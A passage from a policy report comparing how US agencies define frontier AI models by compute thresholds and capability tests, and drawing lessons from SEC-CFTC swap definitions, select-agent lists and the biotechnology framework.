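The rules also apply at different points in a model's life. BIS's proposal covered plans for the next six months. Executive Order 14409 provides for government access shortly before trusted partners receive a model. Treasury considers what an investor knew at the time of a deal, or could have learned through "a reasonable and diligent inquiry." An investor that later discovers facts that would have brought the deal under the rule has 30 days to notify Treasury.

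A model's status can therefore change between checks. Suppose a developer releases a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations, then improves it with another 2 × 10^25 operations of reinforcement learning. An agency that checked at release would record the model as below 10^26, while one that checked six months later would find it above 10^26 and already in wide use.

Agencies that agree on a threshold also need to agree on how to change it, because matching definitions can diverge when they are updated separately. Treasury must periodically assess its compute thresholds in consultation with Commerce and publicly announce any changes. BIS promised to update its technical conditions when appropriate. The export control's threshold rose automatically whenever someone published a bigger model. If two agencies agreed on 10^26 today and one later raised its figure to 10^27, only the other agency's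 rule would cover models between the two figures.

### When the threshold is secret

Developers and outside experts can compare BIS's and Treasury's published numbers with each other, but not with the threshold for a covered frontier model. IAPS, an AI policy think tank, points out that Executive Order 14409 does not specify which factors go into the threshold or how much of it officials will make public.

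Secrecy protects the NSA's tests, but it makes mismatches hard to find. If the tests missed a model that CISA considered dangerous, only officials with access to both agencies' work would know. Another agency would also have trouble using the threshold in a public regulation, because the regulated companies could not read the test.

A developer that asks officials whether its model is in scope has to plan the release before they answer, and it cannot predict how a change in training would affect their decision.

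### Five invented models

The example below applies four tests to five invented models. Three are real: Executive Order 14110's interim threshold, Treasury's thresholds and Executive Order 14409. The fourth is a hypothetical rule that covers every model above 10^26 operations and no others. The distilled model learned from the closed general model in the first row, and the biology model was trained mostly on sequence data. Except in Treasury's column, the table counts only the operations used to train the model itself. It also assumes that all four tests are in force and apply to every developer.

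| Invented model | Executive Order 14110, interim | Treasury's numbers | Executive Order 14409 | Hypothetical 10^26 test | Result on paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed general model, 5 × 10^26 | Meets | Prohibited | Depends on its cyber skills | Meets | Overlap |
| Open-weight model, 2 × 10^26 | Meets | Prohibited | Could meet the order's test; framework reportedly excludes it | Meets | Overlap |
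| Distilled closed model, 3 × 10^24, strong cyber skills | Misses | Notification on its own training; prohibited once Treasury adds the larger model's | Probably meets | Misses | Overlap of Treasury and the NSA; gap if the 10^26 test stood alone |
| Biology model, 2 × 10^24 | Meets, above 10^23 | Prohibited, above 10^24 | Misses, unless it also has cyber skills | Misses | Overlap; gap if the 10^26 test stood alone |
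| General model, 5 × 10^25 | Misses | Prohibited | Depends on its cyber skills | Misses | Treasury alone, or an overlap if the NSA covers it |

The hypothetical test covers the two largest models but misses the two that the example describes as having dangerous skills. The distilled model is the hardest to classify with any compute threshold. Its own training used about one thirty-third of 10^26 operations, but the total rises to 5.03 × 10^26 if the larger model's training is included. Treasury includes that training, so its rule covers the distilled model. An agency with the same threshold that counted only the model's own training would not cover it.

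All five models exceed at least 10^23, so none falls in a gap if Treasury's thresholds count. But that result is misleading because Treasury has no authority over most of the developers who might build such models.

### Meeting a number and falling under a rule

A model can exceed an agency's threshold while its developer is outside the agency's jurisdiction. For example, an American laboratory can train a model with 5 × 10^26 operations, fifty times Treasury's threshold for prohibited investments, and accept American investment without notifying Treasury, because the rule covers only investment in companies tied to China.

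The next table shows which federal definitions applied to the same five models in early December 2026. In the column for a Chinese developer, we assume the developer is seeking American investment.

| Invented model | American developer | Chinese developer |
|---|---|---|
| Closed general model, 5 × 10^26 | Voluntary early access if the NSA covers it; possible conflict if Commerce also restricts it by letter | Treasury prohibits the investment |
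| Open-weight model, 2 × 10^26 | Reportedly outside the framework; gap if it has dangerous cyber skills | Treasury prohibits the investment |
| Distilled closed model, 3 × 10^24, strong cyber skills | Voluntary early access is likely | Treasury prohibits the investment, after adding the larger model's training |
| Biology model, 2 × 10^24 | None; gap if it could help someone make a weapon | Treasury prohibits the investment |
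| General model, 5 × 10^25 | Voluntary early access if the NSA covers it | Treasury prohibits the investment |

The clearest gap is in biology models, because none of the definitions compared here would bring an American one to the government's attention. The lower threshold for such models ended with Executive Order 14110, before BIS carried out the separate survey it had planned for them, and the 2026 order concerns cyber capabilities. Other federal rules may still apply to a laboratory's biological work.

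Where Treasury's rule prohibits an investment in a Chinese developer, it restricts only the American investor. The developer can still train the model with money from other sources and release it. If the developer rents American-made chips overseas to train it, BIS's November 2026 rule may require a license.

The framework may also leave out more than the second table shows, because it reportedly covers only state-of-the-art models. A small distilled model could be excellent at breaking into computers but mediocre at most other things. Officials could cover it as state of the art for its cyber skills or exclude it for its general ability.

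### When an overlap becomes a conflict

The published definitions do not appear to impose duties that contradict each other. A company can file a quarterly report, give the NSA early access and have an auditor examine its controls, all for the same model.

The AI Diffusion Rule would have created a duplication of this kind. Companies seeking BIS's approval to run large data centers abroad would have had to follow Treasury's investment rule, even if they were foreign companies that Treasury could not otherwise regulate. This was sensible because BIS avoided writing a second, different investment test. But applicants would have had to send any investment notices to BIS with their applications, and American companies would have had to send the same notices to Treasury.

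Designation by letter could cause more conflict. Under Executive Order 14409, developers and federal officials are to choose trusted partners that receive a covered frontier model early. Commerce's June letter to Anthropic required a license for access by foreign persons. The officials running the framework might choose an American bank whose security staff includes foreign citizens. The developer would then need a license from Commerce to give those employees access, even though other federal officials had selected the bank to receive the model.

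Commerce repaired such a conflict two weeks later, when its second letter exempted certain trusted partners. But this kind of repair depends on officials noticing the problem and on the developer being able to wait.

Commerce also reversed its own position on remote use. Its January 2025 conditions for data centers expressly allowed companies to offer access to AI models through a programming interface, which lets customers use a model without receiving its weights. Commerce had abandoned those conditions by June 2026, when its letter restricted that kind of access. A developer following both policies would have had to change its business within seventeen months.

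### How a fixed number ages

Better training methods make a compute threshold outdated even if every agency adopts it and counts the same way. If efficiency improves by a constant factor each year, the calculation is:

operations needed later = operations needed now ÷ (yearly factor)^years

If the number of operations needed to train an equally capable model fell to a third every year, matching today's 10^26-operation model would take 3.7 × 10^24 operations after three years, which is 1/27 of the threshold.

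Threefold is only an assumption, and the result is sensitive to it:

| Yearly improvement | Needed after one year | After two years | After three years | Time until 10^25 is enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 5 × 10^25 | 2.5 × 10^25 | 1.3 × 10^25 | 3.3 years |
| Threefold | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 2.1 years |
| Fivefold | 2 × 10^25 | 4 × 10^24 | 8 × 10^23 | 1.4 years |

After three years, the fivefold figure is about sixteen times lower than the twofold one, so an official who wanted to lower the threshold to keep pace would have to know the rate quite precisely or else measure what the new models can do. Treasury's prohibition threshold of 10^25 would still cover the matching model after three years at the twofold rate, but at the threefold rate the model would fall below it and remain above only Treasury's notification threshold.

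A fixed threshold also lets increasingly capable models stay just below it. At the threefold rate, a developer that stopped at 9.9 × 10^25 operations in the third year would have a model as capable as one that would have needed 2.7 × 10^27 at the start. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* applies Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops working well once people make it a target. A developer that wants to avoid a rule has a reason to find training methods that use fewer counted operations.

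Distillation can lower costs much more than a year of ordinary progress does. *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (Maldonado) also lists other shortcuts, including quantization, pruning (removing parts of a model that contribute little) and sparse upcycling (turning an existing model into one that uses only some of its parameters at a time). All of them let a developer keep much of a large model's behavior at a fraction of the cost.

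Maldonado adds that newer reasoning models do much of their computing when they answer a question. Training compute does not include that work. A user who lets such a model run for an hour may get far better results than one who allows it a minute, with no difference in training compute. Capability test results also depend on how much time and computing the testers allow, so two agencies could run the same cyber test on the same model and reach different conclusions.

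### How many models pass

Growing training budgets, by contrast, bring more models over a fixed threshold. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) starts from estimates by Epoch AI and forecasts model counts through the end of 2028. It assumes that total computing for AI grows about fourfold a year, divides that total between training and other uses, and spreads the training share across models of different sizes according to the pattern of 2017 to 2023.

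| Threshold | Public models in April 2025 | Median forecast for the end of 2028 | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 operations | About 30 | 165 | 103 to 306 |
| 10^26 operations | 2 | 81 | 45 to 148 |

The number of models above 10^26 would grow about fortyfold in less than four years. Maldonado cites Epoch AI's projection of roughly 30 notable models by 2027, which is broadly consistent with the forecast for 2028. When BIS proposed its reporting rule in 2024, it estimated that zero to fifteen companies exceeded its thresholds for models and clusters.

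These counts do not show how many developers a federal rule would cover. Kumar and Manning warn that their totals include models made and offered only in other countries, which the American export rule would not have covered. The totals also leave out modified versions of existing models, which some rules cover. The forecasts rely on a database of notable models, so they probably miss some less prominent ones. These problems affect the count above 10^25 more than its precision suggests, because that group includes many models well behind the leaders.

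The forecasts are different for a threshold that moves with the leading model. A rule covering every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run would cover a median of 14 to 16 new models each year from 2025 to 2028, with a 90 percent range of 6 to 35. The number stays manageable because older and smaller models drop out. But a model with dangerous skills would still be dangerous after it drops out. If the largest training run grows fourfold a year, a model that was once the largest leaves the category after about 20 months.

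Greater efficiency can let dangerous models fall below a fixed threshold, while larger budgets can push ordinary commercial models above it. Raising the threshold would exclude more of the ordinary models, but also more of the efficient, dangerous ones.

### The supercomputer limits

Both the number and the unit in a US export-control threshold have gone out of date before. The supercomputer limits of the 1990s were set in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* recounts that the Clinton administration kept raising the limit to avoid making the American computer industry less competitive.

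One revision was never enough because commercial machines kept getting faster. Suppose officials set a limit at four times the speed of a good commercial machine, and commercial speeds double every two years. Ordinary machines reach the limit after four years, and doubling it then adds only two more. Officials can keep up only by revising the limit as fast as the industry improves, and a rulemaking that takes a year and a half uses up most of the time each revision adds.

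When MTOPS stopped being useful, officials needed a different way to measure computer performance, because raising the threshold would not fix the problem. The export controls achieved little for several years.

The comparison with AI is imperfect because MTOPS measured the speed of a machine that an exporter wanted to sell, whereas training compute measures work done before a model exists. BIS's current limit on data centers is closer to the MTOPS limit because it is also based on the theoretical speed of hardware. For AI models, as computing shifts from training to use, training compute could become less and less informative to officials, as MTOPS did, even though the total would remain accurate.

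The controls in this history failed mainly because the agreed measure they relied on became obsolete, not because agencies disagreed. If several agencies shared an outdated definition of a frontier model, they would all make the same mistake.

### Harms so far

The failure of the supercomputer limits is documented, but most of the harms people attribute to mismatched AI definitions are predictions. No publicly known attack appears to have involved a model that escaped federal attention because two agencies defined frontier models differently. Comparing the rules shows that the clearest gap is for American biology models, but there is no public example of anyone exploiting it.

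President Trump rescinded Executive Order 14110 in January 2025, so nobody could observe over several years whether its main compute threshold covered the right models. BIS wrote in 2024 that the threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use." Maldonado identifies Grok 3, released in February 2025, as the first model to pass it. BIS could in principle have learned about such a model during its training.

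The evidence on compliance costs is also thin. BIS estimated that its reporting rule would take all respondents combined 5,000 hours a year. Divided among fifteen companies, that is about 333 hours each, or roughly two months of one employee's time. A large AI company could spare that time, and probably enough for two or three similar reports. But the estimate came from the agency proposing the rule, and no company ever had to test it. Several companies and groups told Treasury that its definition of an AI system was too broad and would include ordinary products. Treasury kept the definition but added notes explaining when a company that uses someone else's model is outside the rule. Neither the complaints nor Treasury's response shows how much the broader wording would have cost.

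Anthropic had a documented disruption in June 2026, when Fable 5 was unavailable or restricted for about nineteen days after Commerce's first letter. Commerce caused the disruption by naming the model in an unpublished order. A common definition would not necessarily have prevented this, because an agency with separate legal authority could still have sent the letter.

Evidence about the newest definition will be the hardest to obtain. If the NSA's tests miss a dangerous model, officials may learn of the mistake from a classified investigation and never disclose it. The absence of known failures since August is therefore weak evidence that the threshold works.

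## How did two financial regulators settle who regulates swaps?

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) argued for 35 years over which agency regulated certain financial contracts. In 2010 Congress ordered them to write the key definitions together. They did so in 2012, and in June 2026 they asked the public what to change.

The dispute involves three kinds of product. A security is a tradable investment such as a share or a bond. A future is a standardized, exchange-traded contract to buy or sell something at a fixed price on a later date. A swap is a contract in which two parties exchange payments that depend on something else, such as an interest rate, a share price or a borrower's default. The SEC regulates securities and the CFTC regulates futures, but some products, such as a future on a bond, involve both categories.

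### One product under two laws

Congress created the CFTC in 1974 and gave it exclusive authority over futures on almost anything, including financial instruments. In September 1975 the CFTC approved the Chicago Board of Trade as a market for futures on Ginnie Mae certificates. These are shares in pools of home mortgages, and the Government National Mortgage Association guarantees them. Trading began on October 20. The certificates were securities, and on November 13 the SEC (1975) wrote to the CFTC's chairman about the new contracts.

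The argument reached court after the SEC allowed a rival exchange to trade options on the same certificates. (An option gives its buyer the right, but not the duty, to buy or sell at a set price.) The Board of Trade asked a federal appeals court to overturn the SEC's approval. In *Board of Trade v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (1982), the court found that the certificates were both "commodities" and "securities," so both agencies had some claim to the product. It held that the SEC had no power of its own to permit the options and that nobody could trade them until the CFTC acted.

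Meanwhile, the agencies' chairmen, John Shad of the SEC and Philip Johnson of the CFTC, had negotiated a division of authority. Under the Shad-Johnson accord of December 1981, the SEC would regulate options on securities, and the CFTC would regulate futures on broad stock indexes and on certain government securities. Futures on a single company's shares stayed off the market. Congress put the accord into law with some changes, and the Supreme Court vacated the appeals court's ruling as moot in 1982.

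The accord sorted products by type, so it worked well only for products that fit a single type. In 1989 the SEC approved plans by three exchanges to trade "index participations." A buyer paid roughly the current value of a stock index, received payments in place of dividends, and could later cash out at the index's new value. The SEC considered these contracts securities, while the CFTC considered them futures.

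*Chicago Mercantile Exchange v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (1989) explains how the law then divided hybrid products between the two agencies. The CFTC was the sole regulator of a product that was both a security and a future, and the SEC was the sole regulator of one that was both a future and an option on a security. The judges concluded that index participations were both securities and futures, and set aside the SEC's approval of them. Because each hybrid had only one regulator, a small change in a contract's design could move it from one agency to the other.

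### The swaps that neither agency regulated

Banks mostly negotiated swaps privately, away from the exchanges that the two agencies supervised. In the Commodity Futures Modernization Act of 2000, Congress excluded most swaps between large, sophisticated parties from commodities law. It also excluded swap agreements from the definition of a security, according to the CFTC and SEC's *Further Definition of “Swap,” “Security-Based Swap,” and “Security-Based Swap Agreement”* (2012). The SEC could still pursue fraud, manipulation and insider trading in many swaps tied to securities, but neither agency could make swap dealers register, hold capital against losses or report their trades.

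Even the SEC's remaining powers had a gap. A credit default swap pays its buyer if a borrower defaults. Insider trading restrictions applied to a credit default swap on a company's bonds, but not to one on a single loan to the same company.

The insurance group AIG sold credit default swaps on large amounts of mortgage debt. When the housing market collapsed, it could not meet its counterparties' demands for collateral, and the federal government rescued it in September 2008. Neither the SEC nor the CFTC had the authority to require collateral for swaps, though a regulator with full authority over them might also have missed the danger.

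### What Congress ordered in 2010

President Obama signed the Dodd-Frank Act, the main financial reform law after the crisis, on July 21, 2010. Title VII of the act assigned swaps to the CFTC and "security-based swaps" to the SEC. Congress defined a swap very broadly, using six alternative tests, and then excluded some products that already had a regulator, such as futures and options on securities. A security-based swap, as the CFTC and SEC's *Joint Request for Comment on Further Definition of “Swap” and “Security-Based Swap”* (2026) restates the law, is one based on any of the following:

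- a single security or loan;
- a "narrow-based security index," which is roughly an index with few companies in it or a few that dominate it;
- an event relating to one issuer of securities, or to the issuers in a narrow-based index, that directly affects the issuer's finances.

Congress wrote each of these two definitions only once. Commodities law defines a swap, securities law defines a security-based swap, and each law refers to the other for the term it doesn't define. A third term, "security-based swap agreement," covers swaps that the CFTC regulates but in which the SEC can pursue fraud. Congress defined that term in both laws with slightly different exclusions, so the agencies had to announce that they read the two versions the same way.

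Section 712 of the act required the agencies to define all three terms further by joint rule, after consulting the Federal Reserve Board, and to write any joint regulations needed for "mixed swaps," which meet both agencies' definitions. An interpretation of the shared terms takes effect only if both agencies issue it.

Congress also made the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a group of financial regulators chaired by the Treasury Secretary, the tie-breaker. Under the U.S. Code, if the two agencies fail to write the joint rules in a timely manner, either can ask the council to resolve the dispute. After considering information from both, the council can side entirely with one agency or impose a compromise. An agency that refused to negotiate therefore risked losing every disputed point. This process covers the writing of the joint rules, but not later disagreements about how to classify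 a particular product.

### How long the joint rule took

The CFTC and SEC asked for early comments in August 2010 and proposed definitions of swap products in spring 2011. FX Markets' *Splits emerge in CFTC and SEC swap product definition rules* reported that the proposal, more than 300 pages long, failed to define the products consistently. The agencies then received about 86 comment letters on the proposal.

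The SEC approved the final version unanimously on July 6, 2012, and the CFTC approved it by four votes to one a few days later. By then it was roughly 600 pages long, according to Treasury & Risk (2012). It took effect on October 12, nearly 27 months after Dodd-Frank became law.

The wait for the definition delayed other reforms. Treasury & Risk counted almost 20 measures on reporting, clearing, trading and record-keeping that the definition would trigger. The law firm Katten (2012) includes among them the requirement that swap dealers register with the CFTC.

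Much of the document explains what is not a swap. One of the statute's six tests covers payments that depend on an event with a possible financial consequence, which, read literally, includes life insurance. The agencies excluded ordinary insurance, interest-rate caps on consumer mortgages and home heating oil agreements, among other things, from the definition. Each agency put matching rules into its own rulebook, under its own numbering, instead of creating a single shared regulation.

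### Classifying a swap on a small index

A swap on one company's shares belongs to the SEC, and a swap on the S&P 500 belongs to the CFTC. Between the two, the agencies use the statutory test for a narrow-based index, which Congress had originally written for futures. An index of shares is generally narrow-based if any one of these is true:

- it contains nine or fewer securities;
- one security makes up more than 30 percent of its weighting;
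- the five largest together make up more than 60 percent;
- trading is thin in the least-weighted securities that make up a quarter of the index (less than $50 million a day in total, or $30 million if the index has 15 or more securities).

The statute has exceptions, including one for certain indexes of at least nine very large and heavily traded companies.

Suppose a pension fund agrees to pay a bank a fixed rate of interest in exchange for the return on a share index. All the shares in the index trade heavily, no exception applies, and neither party can change which shares the index includes. The table classifies five versions of this contract.

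| What the bank's payment follows | Largest weight | Five largest | Class | Regulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 shares, equally weighted | 8.3% | 41.7% | Swap | CFTC; SEC can pursue fraud |
| 12 shares, one at 20%, four at 11%, the rest smaller | 20% | 64% | Security-based swap | SEC |
| 8 shares, equally weighted | 12.5% | 62.5% | Security-based swap | SEC |
| The same 8 shares and the price of oil | 12.5% | 62.5% | Mixed swap | Both |
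| 12 equally weighted shares and the price of oil | 8.3% | 41.7% | Swap | CFTC; SEC can pursue fraud |

The second index contains enough companies, but its five largest make up too much of its weight. The eight-share index is narrow because it has too few shares and its five largest carry too much weight.

The parties classify the contract before they trade, and the classification normally lasts for the contract's life. If the 12-share index later becomes narrow because one company's price rises sharply, the existing contract is still a swap, but a new contract on the index would be a security-based swap. If the fund and the bank amend their contract to follow only eight of the 12 shares, the agencies treat it as a new contract, which the parties must classify again.

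A contract that lets either party change the shares at will counts as narrow from the start, however many shares it follows. The International Swaps and Derivatives Association (ISDA), the industry's trade body, objected in 2011. It wanted the agencies to reclassify such a contract only when someone changed the shares, but the agencies refused.

Contracts on trading platforms need more flexible rules because traders cannot easily move between an SEC market and a CFTC market. An index changes category only after it has been narrow on more than 45 business days in three months, and traders then have a three-month grace period. One trading platform asked for six months, but the agencies replied that it had supplied no data to justify the longer period.

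Congress had designed the original test for American stock markets, so the agencies had to write a separate one for credit default swaps on indexes. They kept the figures of nine, 30 percent and 60 percent, but applied them to borrowers and debt. Instead of trading volume, they considered how much public information was available about the borrowers. The trading platform MarketAxess called the process "exceedingly complex."

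### Mixed swaps

Mixed swaps include one that pays according to both an oil company's share price and the price of oil, and one that pays the higher of the returns on a share and a commodity. The agencies expected few such products. They believed Congress had created the category to prevent gaps between their two sets of rules.

By default, anyone who wants to list, trade or clear a mixed swap must follow both agencies' swap rules. Because those rules could duplicate or contradict each other, the agencies offered two kinds of relief:

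- For a private, uncleared contract in which at least one party has registered with both agencies as a dealer or major participant, all of securities law applies, but only selected parts of commodities law. The selected parts include examinations, enforcement, reporting, capital and limits on the size of positions.
- For other mixed swaps, a firm can request a joint order allowing it to follow one agency's version of parallel rules. The agencies can refuse, but each must publicly explain why if they do not issue an order within 120 days.

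Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, wanted firms to split mixed swaps into separate contracts so that nobody could use the combination to hide what they were trading. The agencies declined because Congress had clearly expected mixed swaps to exist.

Terms that seem minor can also make a swap mixed. A credit default swap on a broad index is an ordinary swap if the parties must settle in cash, but a mixed swap if they must settle by delivering bonds. ISDA argued that the mixed classification was unnecessary because the SEC would have authority over the delivery of the bonds anyway. The agencies wanted securities law to apply from the original sale, so that nobody could use the swap to distribute securities without meeting the usual requirements.

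### Asking both agencies to classify a product

The joint rule lets anyone ask whether a product is a swap, a security-based swap or both. The procedure works as follows:

1. The applicant describes the product's terms and economic purpose, and gives its own classification with reasons.
2. Once the request is complete, the agencies have 120 days to answer. The clock stops while they seek public comment.
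3. The agencies issue a joint interpretation after consulting the Federal Reserve Board, propose a new joint definition, or each explain publicly why they have not answered.

The agencies can also start the process themselves. If one receives a proposal to list a product that is hard to classify, it must promptly notify the other.

CME Group, which runs large futures exchanges, argued that waiting 120 days would make an answer worthless and asked for a 30-day limit. It also wanted the agencies to go to court quickly if they could not agree. The agencies rejected both requests. They had taken the 120 days from a separate Dodd-Frank procedure for products that combine elements of securities and futures, under which either agency can challenge the other's final order in court. Congress provided no such court challenge for swaps, so if the two agencies disagree about one, they may publish their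 reasons for not answering.

The Securities Industry and Financial Markets Association (SIFMA), a trade group, wanted applicants to be allowed to trade in the meantime under their own good-faith classification. The agencies refused because similar products could then fall under different rules, and firms could choose the ones that suited them.

How often firms have used the procedure is unclear. Sidley's *SEC and CFTC Seek Comment on Key Dodd-Frank Swap Definitions* (2026) explains why they might avoid it. The request and its outcome become public at the end, which may reveal a new product to competitors. A firm can avoid the delay and publicity by going ahead without making a request, but it then risks having classified its product wrongly.

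### Two rulebooks and two timetables

The agencies shared their definitions but wrote most of the duties separately. By the time the joint rule appeared in August 2012, the CFTC had finished its rules on swap reporting, dealers' records and the databases that collect trades, but the SEC had only proposed its rules on reporting and databases.

The joint definition determined which agency would regulate a dealer, but not when regulation would begin. Swap dealers began registering with the CFTC around the end of 2012, but the SEC did not require dealers in security-based swaps to register until the fall of 2021. For almost nine years, a large dealer in swaps on the 12-share index above had to register, while a dealer in swaps on the eight-share index did not.

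The duties also differ in detail. Charltons Quantum reports that the CFTC requires firms to report up to 128 data elements, while the SEC generally asks for less. In 2012, the CFTC also adopted rules against structuring a deal to evade its swap requirements, but the SEC adopted no equivalent in the joint rule.

### Harmonization in 2025 and 2026

The agencies have recently tried to bring these rulebooks closer together. In September 2025, SEC Chairman Paul Atkins and CFTC Acting Chairman Caroline Pham issued a joint statement about "event contracts," which pay out if a stated event happens. Mondaq's *Harmonizing The Divide* (2026) quotes their view that the agencies should look for ways to make these contracts available "regardless of where the jurisdictional lines fall."

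On March 11, 2026, the SEC and CFTC signed a memorandum of understanding that replaced one from 2018 (Riely, Boyle and colleagues, *SEC and CFTC Enter Historic Memorandum of Understanding, Launch Joint Harmonization Initiative*, 2026). Its priorities include clearer product definitions. It provides for regular meetings, data sharing, advance notice and cross-training of staff (Mondaq, *CFTC and SEC Seek Comment on Drawing Clearer Lines*, 2026). But the memorandum is not binding and leaves each agency's statutory authority unchanged (Foley, 2026).

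The agencies then issued their joint request for comment on June 18. Sidley says it was the first time they had comprehensively revisited the 2012 definitions. Of its 15 questions, 11 were about definitions and four were about "alternative compliance," which would let a firm satisfy one agency's rules by following similar rules from the other. The agencies acknowledged that Title VII restricts their power to grant exemptions from some swap provisions. The same day, they also requested comments on aligning their reporting requirements (SEC, 2026).

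The comment period on the definitions closed on August 24. The agencies do not appear to have proposed new joint definitions by early December, so it is too soon to judge whether the memorandum has achieved more than its predecessor.

### What the shared definition settled

Congress resolved most of the dispute through Dodd-Frank, which assigned every swap to at least one agency. The 2000 act had left most swaps without a full regulator. In 1982 the court banned a product that fell under both laws until the CFTC acted, whereas a mixed swap can trade if the parties follow both sets of rules or obtain relief. The joint rule then defined the boundary precisely enough for a bank to classify most index swaps by arithmetic.

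Products are harder to classify when their classification depends on purpose or wording. Sidley gives the example of two swaps on a foreign share. If the share rises 10 percent in yen while the yen falls 5 percent against the dollar, a "quanto" swap pays the investor 10 percent, while a "compo" swap adjusts for the currency change and pays 4.5 percent (1.10 × 0.95 = 1.045). The quanto can be a security-based swap if the currency risk matters only to the dealer's own hedging, but the compo is a mixed swap because both parties have taken on currency risk. Lawyers must therefore determine who bears which risk before they know which agency's rules apply.

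Event contracts raise the question on a larger scale. Trading on prediction markets registered with the CFTC exceeded $25 billion in 2025, according to Mondaq, and CFTC staff have warned that some of the contracts may fall under the SEC. A contract that pays $1 if a company's chief executive resigns looks like a swap. It would be a security-based swap if the resignation "directly affects" the company's finances, and the agencies have asked the public whether to clarify that phrase. A contract that pays $1 if the company's shares close above $100 closely resembles options that already trade on securities exchanges. If it is legally one of those options, it falls outside both swap definitions and the SEC regulates it.

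## How have other agencies shared a definition?

The SEC and CFTC share their swap definitions because Congress ordered them to write a joint rule. Other agencies have used looser arrangements. Some keep matching lists or apply similar tests in a set order, while others work from a White House policy or a model text that nobody has to adopt.

### Matching lists of dangerous pathogens

A 1996 law required American laboratories to register before sending certain dangerous germs and toxins to one another, but not if they only kept them. When somebody mailed anthrax spores to senators and journalists in 2001, the government had no complete list of the laboratories that held the bacterium. The following year Congress required laboratories to register if they possessed, used or transferred any germ or toxin on a federal list of "select agents."

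Two departments regulate anthrax because it kills both people and cattle. Congress gave the Department of Health and Human Services authority over threats to human health, which it exercises through the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). The Department of Agriculture covers threats to animals and plants through its Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS). Agents that both agencies regulate, such as anthrax, are called "overlap select agents" (APHIS, 2024). Other agents fall under only one agency: CDC regulates the Ebola virus, and APHIS regulates the virus that causes foot-and-mouth disease.

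Congress also told the two departments to coordinate their rules for overlap agents and set up a single registration system. Each department kept its own regulation, but the two have usually issued changes together. According to APHIS's *Agricultural Bioterrorism Protection Act of 2002* (2005), the two agencies amended their interim rules on the same day in November 2003 so laboratories could receive provisional registration certificates.

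Suppose a veterinary school works with anthrax, which is on both lists, and with virulent Newcastle disease virus, a poultry pathogen that only APHIS lists. It registers once:

1. The school applies to either CDC or APHIS. In an older set of frequently asked questions, CDC and APHIS call the agency in charge of a registration the "lead agency" and describe it as the laboratory's single point of contact.
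2. The FBI checks the people who will have access to the agents.
3. The lead agency reviews the laboratory's safety and security, and the school receives one certificate covering both pathogens.

The Federal Select Agent Program, which the two agencies run together, had 230 registered institutions in 2024. CDC handles 84 percent of registrations.

The program lists 63 agents and toxins, and the departments must review the lists at least every two years. Finishing a review can take much longer. CDC opened the docket for one in 2020, but the departments did not publish their parallel proposals until January 2024, according to the Federal Select Agent Program's *What's New* (2024). The final rules, published at the end of that year, made several changes, including removing three species of *Brucella*, bacteria that infect livestock and sometimes people, from both lists.

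CDC can add an agent much faster in an emergency. In November 2021 it listed laboratory-made viruses that combine parts of the original SARS virus and the virus that causes COVID-19. The rule took effect immediately, and CDC accepted comments afterwards. Somebody still has to recognize a new danger before either agency can list it.

Van Arsdale and Frazier name the program as a possible guide for regulating frontier AI, but they note that inspectors are often not independent, high-risk work does not always get priority, and investigations can be slow. None of these drawbacks concerns the shared list. One part of the process seems fairly quick, since by the program's own figures inspectors took an average of 19 days to issue final reports in the period it described in 2024.

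### A presidential framework for biotechnology

In the 1980s, Congress had passed no law specifically for genetic engineering, so agencies applied older laws on drugs, pesticides, chemicals and plant pests. Several agencies could claim authority over the same product, and each might define genetic engineering differently. In June 1986, President Reagan approved a common policy, which the White House (1986) described as a comprehensive way to ensure the safety of biotechnology research and products.

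The policy told agencies to seek consistent definitions of the organisms they reviewed, as far as their statutes allowed. If a product needed review by more than one agency, one of them would take the lead. A committee of officials from the agencies supplied two definitions:

- an intergeneric organism is one that scientists have deliberately formed by combining genetic material from different genera (a genus is a group of related species);
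- a pathogen is a virus or microorganism that can cause disease in other living things.

The Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology* (1986) called these definitions critical to the policy and asked for public comments on them.

The first definition was easy to apply because biologists could usually tell whether two species belonged to the same genus. But genus is a poor guide to danger. Adding a harmless gene from another genus would make an organism intergeneric, while adding a risky gene from the same genus would not. Taxonomists also revise their categories. In 1992 they moved several species of *Pseudomonas* bacteria into a new genus, *Burkholderia*. That change alone made it intergeneric to combine genes from one of those species with genes from a species that stayed in *Pseudomonas*.

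A White House statement that year on the scope of federal oversight took a different approach. Where their statutes left them a choice, agencies were to consider the product's characteristics, its intended use and the environment it would enter. How the product was made was not supposed to matter by itself. Agencies were to add oversight only when the reduction in risk was worth more than the cost.

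This gave them a common principle, but not a common test. Each agency still had to find its authority in its own statutes:

- The Department of Agriculture asked whether an engineered organism contained genetic material from a plant pest, or whether its makers had used one to modify it.
- The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) kept "intergeneric" as the test for new microorganisms under the chemicals law, and used a separate law for pesticides.
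- The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) treated an intentional change to an animal's DNA as a drug.

Agriculture's test sometimes led the department to treat similar products differently. In 2011 it told the lawn-care company Scotts that its biotechnology rules did not cover a Kentucky bluegrass engineered to survive the weedkiller glyphosate. Scotts had inserted the genes with a "gene gun," which fires coated metal particles into plant cells, and had used no material from plant pests. The department had regulated an earlier Scotts grass with the same resistance because it contained such material, even though a farmer would have had much the same problem keeping either grass out of a field.

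Gene editing widened this gap because it can change a plant's existing DNA without leaving foreign material behind. In 2016 the department reached the same conclusion about a mushroom that a Pennsylvania State University scientist had edited to brown more slowly. In 2020 it adopted a new rule, under which it exempted some changes that conventional breeding could also produce and reviewed other plants by their traits. But a federal court in California struck down the rule in December 2024, and the department returned to its older test.

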